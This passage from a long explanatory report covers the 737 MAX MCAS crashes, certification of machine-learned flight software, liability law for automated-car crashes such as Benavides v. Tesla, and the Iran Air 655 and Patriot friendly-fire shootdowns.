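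The pilots of Lion Air 610 used their switches to counter MCAS's first movement of the stabiliser, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

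After that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, a remedy that still relied on the crew. The revised manual described the signs of a false sensor reading and included instructions for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

The Ethiopian pilots knew about the switches. After the second MCAS movement, they discussed the switches and apparently used them to turn off the stabiliser motor. But the stabiliser was still set to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before the crash, so the motor had power again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time.

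The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely with no more information about MCAS than the pilots who later crashed. People who blame those pilots can point to this flight as evidence that recovery was possible, but the assessment depended on recovery being almost certain. If crews really failed to recover only once in 10,000 times, the chance of losing two flights out of three would be about three in 100 million.

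The extra alarms were probably the deciding factor. A shaking control column suggests that the aircraft is about to stall, and pilots need a different checklist when airspeed readings disagree. The NTSB compared the two crashes with Air France 447, where a startled crew also failed to identify the underlying fault amid a string of messages.

### How the FAA missed it

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, a common arrangement around the world. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international panel, found that the FAA had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Some Boeing employees doing this work for the FAA reportedly came under undue pressure.

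Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. Boeing's engineers did not consistently update the safety assessments as the design changed, so readers could not easily see what the expanded system might do. MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual, which left the FAA's training specialists without a full understanding of it. Prosecutors later charged Boeing over this.

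The panel did not object to delegation itself. Even an independent reviewer would have had trouble challenging the assumption about pilots, because it followed the FAA's own guidance. The FAA also had very few human factors experts on its certification staff.

### The NTSB's 2019 recommendations

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Make Boeing reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking account of every alert that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
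- Require the same of other manufacturers' large aircraft.
- Tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
- Write those methods into the rules.
- Set design standards for systems that help pilots find the main fault among many alerts.
- Require such systems on large aircraft.

The fourth would do most to fix the underlying weakness. In 2002, well before Boeing designed MCAS, a joint study by the FAA and industry said that methods for judging human error in a design were unsatisfactory.

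### What changed afterwards

The MAX returned to service in the United States after the FAA approved design and training changes in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (U.S. Congress, 2020) directs the FAA to require a new safety assessment for every significant design change to a large aircraft. The assessment must consider effects on the whole aircraft and use "realistic pilot response times". The manufacturer must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* says the act also requires closer oversight of delegated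 work and a review of the FAA's guidance on human factors.

The act did not define a realistic response time. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to document failures and pilots' responses more clearly, and to consider changing the design if a crew may not respond in time. This is an improvement, but manufacturers can still treat a response as successful in their analysis if it looks reasonable. The FAA's 2024 rule lists older NTSB recommendations among those it addresses, but not the seven from 2019.

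Better evidence depends partly on who takes the tests. Cardosi and colleagues warn that test pilots do not represent ordinary crews well, because experts diagnose problems differently. The 2020 act calls for airline pilots with varied experience, including some from foreign airlines. FAA staff whom the researchers interviewed welcomed the airline pilots but thought that including foreign ones would make the results harder to interpret, because the FAA does not control their training. Yet pilots at foreign airlines will fly the aircraft too, and both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines. Any extra variation in the results when these pilots take part is useful information about the design.

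GAMA (2023), a manufacturers' trade association, included pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots in its recommendations after the crashes. GAMA acknowledged in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* that industry guidance still lacked detailed criteria for choosing these pilots.

Starting at the end of 2022, the act also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system ranks alerts by urgency and helps the crew decide what to do first. The 737's older cockpit does not meet this standard. Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, but in return required that the whole MAX fleet get a further check on the angle readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

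The FAA has now approved both the 737 MAX 7 (CAPA, *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7*) and the larger MAX 10. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the MAX 10's approval in October 2026 triggered the new requirements. Newly built aircraft have one year to comply, and those already flying have three. Boeing (2026) says the MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system.

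### Why learned software fits badly

The conventional software that lands airliners follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. In machine learning, the rules come from training rather than from engineers. To build a system that finds a runway in a camera image, engineers show a neural network many labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its answers are mostly right.

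This undermines the usual software checks. Engineers can require the network to find the runway, but they cannot trace any one of its numbers to a requirement. Running every statement in the code proves almost nothing, because a typical network performs much the same calculations on every picture. A test with a single image may run nearly the whole program without showing how the network will handle fog.

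Testing cannot show that a system meets the strictest safety requirement. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Adding a second neural network helps less than adding a second sensor, because two networks trained on similar images may misread the same unusual runway. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the chance of two such networks failing together by multiplying their failure rates.

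A more practical approach is to use conventional software to check the network's answer. If the runway position from the camera differs by 200 metres from the position given by satellite navigation, the software can reject the network's answer and command a climb. Engineers can then certify the checking software to a high level and the network to a lower one. This works as long as the software can detect a wrong answer and the aircraft has a safe alternative, which is harder to guarantee in the last seconds before touchdown.

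EASA sorts uses of AI by how much authority the person keeps. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the system works, show that the training data represent those conditions, and give users understandable explanations.

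The FAA's roadmap, published in July 2024, is less detailed. It separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, and proposes starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. Evidence about a system stays valid if the system stops changing, but one that keeps learning may no longer be the system the FAA approved. Both agencies are looking to SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE for a joint technical standard.

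### Passenger aircraft without a pilot

Once the pilot is removed, certification can no longer assume that a pilot will recover from a failure. Losing reliable speed readings may be a major failure with a capable crew on board. Without a crew, it is catastrophic unless the aircraft can deal with it by itself, so its probability must meet the one-in-a-billion limit and no single fault may cause it. Removing the pilot goes much further than eMCO, where a second pilot is asleep but still on board.

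Remote staff on the ground can do only part of what the pilot did. They can choose another landing site when there are minutes to spare, but they cannot be relied on to handle a failure that leaves ten seconds to respond, especially if the same failure cuts the radio link.

Small electric air taxis that take off vertically are the most likely aircraft to use such functions first. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit even to these small aircraft if they carry passengers over built-up areas. EU drone rules from 2019 place any unmanned aircraft designed to carry people in the strictest category, which requires certification. The operating rules the EU adopted for air taxis in 2024 were for aircraft with a pilot on board.

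In the United States, scheduled airliners must carry at least two pilots, and the FAA's 2024 operating rules for air taxis also assume a pilot on board. A company that wants to fly without a pilot on board must agree its design requirements with the FAA case by case. Wisk Aero has chosen this process for a four-seat air taxi that ground staff would supervise. China's regulator acted sooner, certifying the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot's controls on board, in October 2023.

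## Deciding who answers for a crash

Approval and certification make crashes rarer but cannot prevent them all. When an automated car or aircraft crashes, courts have to decide who pays the victims and whether to punish anyone. Both decisions can depend on what happened in the few seconds around a handover.

### Four questions, in order

Courts and investigators first ask whether the person, the machine or both at once were in control. They then check the records for evidence.

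The next question is who owed which duty. The driver of a Level 2 car has a duty to watch the road even while the car steers. A Level 3 fallback user mainly has a duty to respond when the car asks. The manufacturer's duty concerns design decisions it made years before the crash.

Finally, who answers for a crash depends on whether the case is civil or criminal. In a civil case, the victim asks for money and usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same crash can therefore end with a company paying millions, a driver getting a criminal record, both, or neither.

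### What the recorders store

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when the car detects a crash. If a car has one, American rules have long required it to store speed, accelerator and brake use for the five seconds before impact, mostly at two readings a second. A car at 62 mph travels about 14 metres between those readings. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that increases this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second.

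These recorders date from a time when the driver did all the driving. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires Level 3 cars to keep a separate log of handovers. The log records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, or detects a severe failure or a collision. It also records when the driver overrides the system. The log has room for 2,500 entries, and its timestamps may be wrong by up to a second, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. German law has a similar requirement and obliges the keeper of the car to preserve the data for three years after an accident.

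A log like this can show that the driver took the wheel 12 seconds after the request, but not whether the driver understood what was happening on the road by then.

The last seconds are hard to interpret even with good data, because the driver and the car can share control. A driver who presses the accelerator may override the car's speed control while the car keeps steering. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that her family sued both Tesla and the driver. The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The driver's account and the NTSB's finding could both be partly true, since a driver can believe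 that the car is driving while overriding it.

The system may also switch itself off just before impact. A record that it was off when the car crashed would then be accurate but misleading.

Aircraft recorders store far more than car recorders, but investigators use them to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so lawyers on each side hire their own experts to reconstruct the same few seconds.

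### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. This is easy to show when a driver hits a parked car while reaching for a phone.

In a product liability case, the victim has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Florida courts use two tests for a defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that Florida courts judge a design by what engineers knew when the company made the product.

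The fullest form of strict liability requires neither carelessness nor a defect. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, must compensate anyone the car injures on the road, with few exceptions.

Suppose a car with driver assistance hits a stationary van because the software missed it and the driver was not looking. The van's driver could win a negligence claim against the car's driver with little more than a police report. A claim against the manufacturer would need experts to examine the software and propose a better design. Under the German rule, the van's driver would only have to show that the car caused the injury.

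When two parties are at fault for a crash, in some places each pays only its own share of the damages. In others, the victim can collect the full amount from either party, and the two then settle their shares between themselves.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

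The times below come from the undisputed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) and from distances in a video that the jury saw. Times marked "about" assume a steady 62 mph.

| Before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 66 s | The dashboard shows that cruise control will not brake while McGee presses the accelerator |
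| About 11 s | The junction is in clear view, but McGee is not watching the road |
| About 1.9 s | The car detects a vehicle 170 feet ahead |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot switches itself off and shows a visual alert |
| About 1.3 s | The car detects a pedestrian 116 feet ahead |

The car never sounded a warning about the obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later accepted that watching the road was his job. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

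In the three months the driver had owned the car, it had suspended Autopilot 23 times because he ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla's records showed this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on Card Sound Road.

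### The missing data

Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a recording of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the company told the victims' lawyers for years that it did not have the recording. In 2024 the lawyers hired a hacker, who found the data in a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the data on its own servers.

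Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay for recovering them. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy".

Tesla said the recording proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been looking. The victims' lawyers said it proved that the car had detected the danger and had not warned him.

A warning at the moment of detection would probably have come too late, since a driver bent over a phone can hardly look up, understand the scene and brake in 1.9 seconds. Automatic braking would have done more. By a rough calculation that allows a third of a second for braking force to build up, full braking from 170 feet would have cut the impact speed from 62 to about 22 mph. Only measures that took effect earlier in the trip could have given McGee enough time to stop.

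### The verdict and the damages

The victims' side argued that the car should have blocked the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). She let the jury consider defective design, failure to warn, and punitive damages.

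In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million. According to Singleton Schreiber, the victims' law firm, $59 million of that was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla's 33% came to about $42.6 million. In Florida each party at fault generally pays only its own percentage, so Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share. McGee had already settled with the victims.

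The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish rather than compensate, and the jury instruction quoted by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) required Tesla's conduct to show "a conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of others.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The victims of the Key Largo crash had never agreed to use Autopilot and did nothing wrong, so blaming the driver did not weaken their claim.

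### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash by overriding the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. It also objected that the jury had heard irrelevant evidence about the missing data, other crashes and Elon Musk's predictions. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

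Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. They argue that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms.

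The argument about false alarms is serious, and later complaints about needless braking support it. The argument about standard features is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a hands-free system that worked only on mapped motorways and watched the driver with a camera. That car had two of the three features, though Tesla can fairly reply that no car had all three.

Causation is harder for the victims to prove. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. The best answer to this is his record of 23 suspensions, which gave Tesla a warning about this driver. A stricter lock-out might have taken Autopilot away from him weeks earlier, although nobody can know how he would have driven without it.

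The punitive damages are the part of the verdict most likely to be reduced. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment and stresses that the jury blamed the driver most. In 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot case, which Tesla says was nearly identical. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages.

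That limit depends on which compensation figure the court triples. If it triples Tesla's own share, the limit is about $128 million and the total would fall to about $170 million. If it triples the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the award would not change. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the two sides agreed on a limit of this kind before the trial but disagreed afterwards about what it meant.

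Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 mph in 2023, killing the driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the company settled in September 2026, after the judge allowed a claim that Tesla had misled buyers about Autopilot. Settlements compensate families but produce no ruling on whether the design was defective.

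### Criminal cases against drivers

Arizona prosecuted the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with the victim's relatives within weeks of the crash.

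A California case ended in a similar way. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people inside. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Tesla. The driver pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

Both people were in the driver's seat and had a clear duty to watch the road, so their conduct fitted offences written for ordinary driving. To convict a company, prosecutors would have had to show that its decisions about design or staffing were criminally negligent and had caused these deaths. The NTSB's finding that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the Tempe crash does not by itself meet that standard.

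China's Supreme People's Court has confirmed that a driver cannot escape prosecution by moving to another seat. In one of its official model cases, a drunk man switched on driver assistance, used an illegal device to get around the car's monitoring, and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove. The court still treated him as the driver and sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

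### Statutes for the moment of handover

These cases all involved someone who was supposed to be watching. Level 3 needs different rules, because the person may look away lawfully.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person commits no offence through the way it drives. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance or being drunk. It ends when the person takes control, or when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out, even if nobody has touched the wheel. The Act does not set this time in seconds, but each type of vehicle must give the person long enough to respond and must deal safely with a person who does not.

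The company behind the vehicle answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and hiding safety information is a crime. A 2018 law gives victims a simpler route to compensation. If a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Act's full scheme is not yet in force.

Germany has let drivers turn away from the road in Level 3 cars since 2017. They have to stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the car prompts them, or when circumstances make it obvious that it can no longer drive itself. The second duty resembles SAE International's example of a burst tyre, which the person should notice without a warning. The law presumes that a driver whose car injures someone was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The keeper pays whether or not anyone was at fault, up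 to €5 million for deaths and injuries, or €10 million if the harm resulted from the use of the automated system.

Chinese courts already have guidance, and a new law may follow. 郑 (2026), in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, reports a discussion among Chinese lawyers of an opinion that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2026. It deals with four situations:

- In an ordinary crash, the usual traffic rules apply. A driver without fault may still have to pay a pedestrian or cyclist up to 10% of the loss.
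- If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim can claim from the manufacturer or the seller.
- If a defect in a car with driver assistance combined with the driver's mistake, each side pays its own share.
- If a company misled buyers about what the car could do, they can claim compensation, and in a case of fraud a refund plus three times the price.

The third rule would have covered a crash like the one in Key Largo, and it divides the loss much as the Florida jury did.

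In August 2026 China's legislature held its first reading of a draft traffic law with a chapter on automated vehicles. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that the draft would move responsibility for violations and crashes to the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is on. The draft may still change. For Level 2 cars, fines and penalty points go to the driver even when the software drives the car through a red light.

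The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and can hold manufacturers liable for defects they introduce through updates. If a manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Such a rule would have changed the dispute over Tesla's missing recording.

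The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its payment because another person helped to cause the harm. If the directive had applied to the Key Largo crash and a court had found a defect, the victims could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla instead of a third. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

### Airlines, Airbus and Boeing

Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, airlines must compensate for the death or injury of passengers in accidents on board international flights. Claimants do not have to work out whether the pilot or the autopilot was at fault. For the first 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) per passenger, the airline cannot avoid paying by arguing that it was not at fault. Above that amount, it must pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else alone was responsible. The airline can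 then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer. The treaty rules out punitive damages.

Compensation can be settled without deciding who deserves blame. After the crash of Air France 447, French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter, and a Paris court acquitted both in April 2023. The court found that both companies had been careless, for instance in handling earlier problems with the speed probes, but it was not certain that this had caused the crash. That was enough for civil liability but not for a conviction. At the appeal trial in autumn 2025, prosecutors asked for convictions, and the court set its judgment for May 2026. The maximum fine was €225,000 for each company.

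In 2021 American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. They did not charge it over the deaths. They agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance. In 2024 they said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the government made a new agreement worth $1.1 billion and asked the judge to dismiss the case. He did so in November, though he criticised the agreement for not holding Boeing properly to account. The victims' families challenged the dismissal.

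Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, whom they accused of misleading the FAA's training specialists. A jury acquitted him in 2022. In the civil cases, Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight. In November 2025, the first jury to set an amount awarded one family more than $28 million.

### The moral crumple zone

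The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside, except that the person taking the blame protects the system and its makers. Air France 447 was one of her main examples, because public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the fault.

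The cases in this section give her claim a fair test.

| Crash | Person nearest the controls | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Convicted of endangerment; probation | Uber: no charge; settled with relatives |
| Gardena, 2019 | Convicted of manslaughter; probation | Tesla: no charge |
| Key Largo, 2019 | 67% of fault; settled; cited for careless driving, according to Singleton Schreiber | Tesla: 33% of fault; $243 million, under appeal |
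| Air France 447, 2009 | Pilots died | Air France and Airbus: acquitted in 2023; new trial on appeal in 2025 |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots died | Boeing: paid penalties and compensation; charge dismissed in 2025 |

The criminal outcomes in the car cases fit her pattern well, but the civil outcomes mostly do not, because companies paid large sums to victims and, in Key Largo, a jury punished the manufacturer more heavily than anyone had punished the driver. After the 737 MAX crashes, some early commentators blamed the pilots, but investigators soon turned to the plane's design and Boeing's assumptions.

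Cruise is a useful comparison because its car had no driver. Prosecutors charged the company with filing a false report, not with dragging the pedestrian, so even with no driver to blame, no one was held criminally responsible for the car's driving.

The best reply to Elish is that some of these people were not scapegoats. The Tempe operator kept looking away from the road, and McGee had ignored warnings for months. Both could have done what they had agreed to do. If the law excused them because a machine was steering, other drivers would have less reason to watch the road.

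This reply shows that the drivers deserved some blame, but blaming them does not excuse the companies. Uber had removed safeguards that might have caught the operator's lapse. Elish's argument is therefore more convincing about criminal law than about compensation, because in a criminal case one person's lapse is easy to identify but a company's many small decisions are hard to connect to a death. The argument also applies much better to the Air France pilots, who faced a confusing cockpit without training for it, than to a driver who picked up a phone.

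Britain's immunity is meant to keep the fallback user from being blamed for a crash they had little control over. How well it works depends on how long the car gives them to respond. If the car allows 10 seconds, a person who needs 12 loses the protection before they are ready.

### One late takeover under three legal systems

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself on a motorway when it detects road works and prompts its owner to take over. She is reading and doesn't respond, and after ten seconds the car begins to brake. At 12 seconds she looks up, grabs the wheel and swerves into the next lane, where she hits a motorcyclist. His losses are one million in the local currency. Assume that Britain's scheme is fully in force and the car's response period is ten seconds.

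In Britain, her immunity ended at ten seconds, and taking the wheel made her the driver anyway. Prosecutors could charge her with causing serious injury by careless driving, but they would have to prove that she drove worse than a careful and competent driver. The motorcyclist could claim the full million from her insurer. If the warning was defective, the insurer could try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer.

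In Germany, the motorcyclist could claim the full million from her as the keeper, and so from her insurer, without proving that she or the car had done anything wrong. A criminal court would ask whether she had responded without undue delay. The law doesn't set a limit in seconds, so a judge could decide that she was already late at six seconds, or that taking 12 was excusable because the warning was unclear.

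In Florida, the motorcyclist would have to prove negligence against her and a defect against the manufacturer. If a jury assigned her 60% of the fault and the manufacturer 40%, he could collect $600,000 from her and $400,000 from the company. If she had only $100,000 in insurance and savings, he would be $500,000 short. He could seek punitive damages only with strong evidence that the company had knowingly ignored the danger.

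Suppose the car itself had drifted into the motorcyclist at eight seconds, before she touched the wheel. In Britain she would not be criminally liable for how it drove, and her insurer would still pay. In Germany the motorcyclist's claim against the keeper would hardly change, except that the higher liability limit would apply. In Florida his claim would depend much more on proving a defect, and the manufacturer's lawyers would probably argue that she should have taken over sooner.

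## How weapons differ from cars and aircraft

The crew of an air defence system, which uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and guides missiles to destroy them, may have as little time as a fallback user who takes over late. But the crew must decide whether to kill, whereas the fallback user may hurt someone by accident. In other ways the crew resemble drivers and pilots. They know the situation mainly from displays, and they can refuse to fire but may have little basis for doing so. Official inquiries into shootdowns in 1988 and 2003 describe two ways this arrangement failed.

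### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a computer system that tracks many aircraft at once, while the crew decides what each one is. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew reported.

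| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away | Label it unknown and assume it is hostile |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet | Announce an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, at 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire |
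| 06:53 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet | Report that it is descending; captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet | Fire two missiles |

The F-14 label probably came from a device that read identification codes but did not follow its target. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but the device kept reading codes from the area around the airport until someone adjusted it by hand. The airliner never sent a military code, and investigators thought the device had picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

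Once the crew believed they were watching a fighter, some of them misread or misremembered the data. The sailor who coordinated information called out a falling altitude while his display showed it rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him, and the large screens could not show altitude. One supervisor later remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

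The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The ship had sent repeated radio warnings without making clear which aircraft they were for, and the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian emergency frequency.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. They were American officers investigating their own side, and Iran did not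 provide the flight recorders, but their finding is more believable because it reflects badly on the crew.

### The Patriot shootings

In 2003 the crews of Patriot, an American missile defence system, made the opposite mistake and trusted the system when it was wrong. On 22 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

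The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification system also had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

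The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook his aircraft for a missile, and that each grew more confident because the others reported the same thing. Two similar radars can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

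The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in which it was used. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose a system recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise nine correct alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false.

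Patriot's error rate per flight was far lower than that, but it still fired at two friendly aircraft for every nine enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, so slowing every decision down would have weakened that defence.

A rule that a person must approve each shot would not have prevented the Iran Air or Tornado shootings, because a person approved both. A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy called the incident preventable. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* adds that the cruiser narrowly missed a second jet.

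### Intended harm and an enemy who adapts

Car and aircraft makers try to prevent all deaths, whereas many weapons are meant to kill. A low death rate therefore doesn't show whether a weapon works properly. It matters whom the weapon kills, and a weapon can hit its target exactly and still kill the wrong people.

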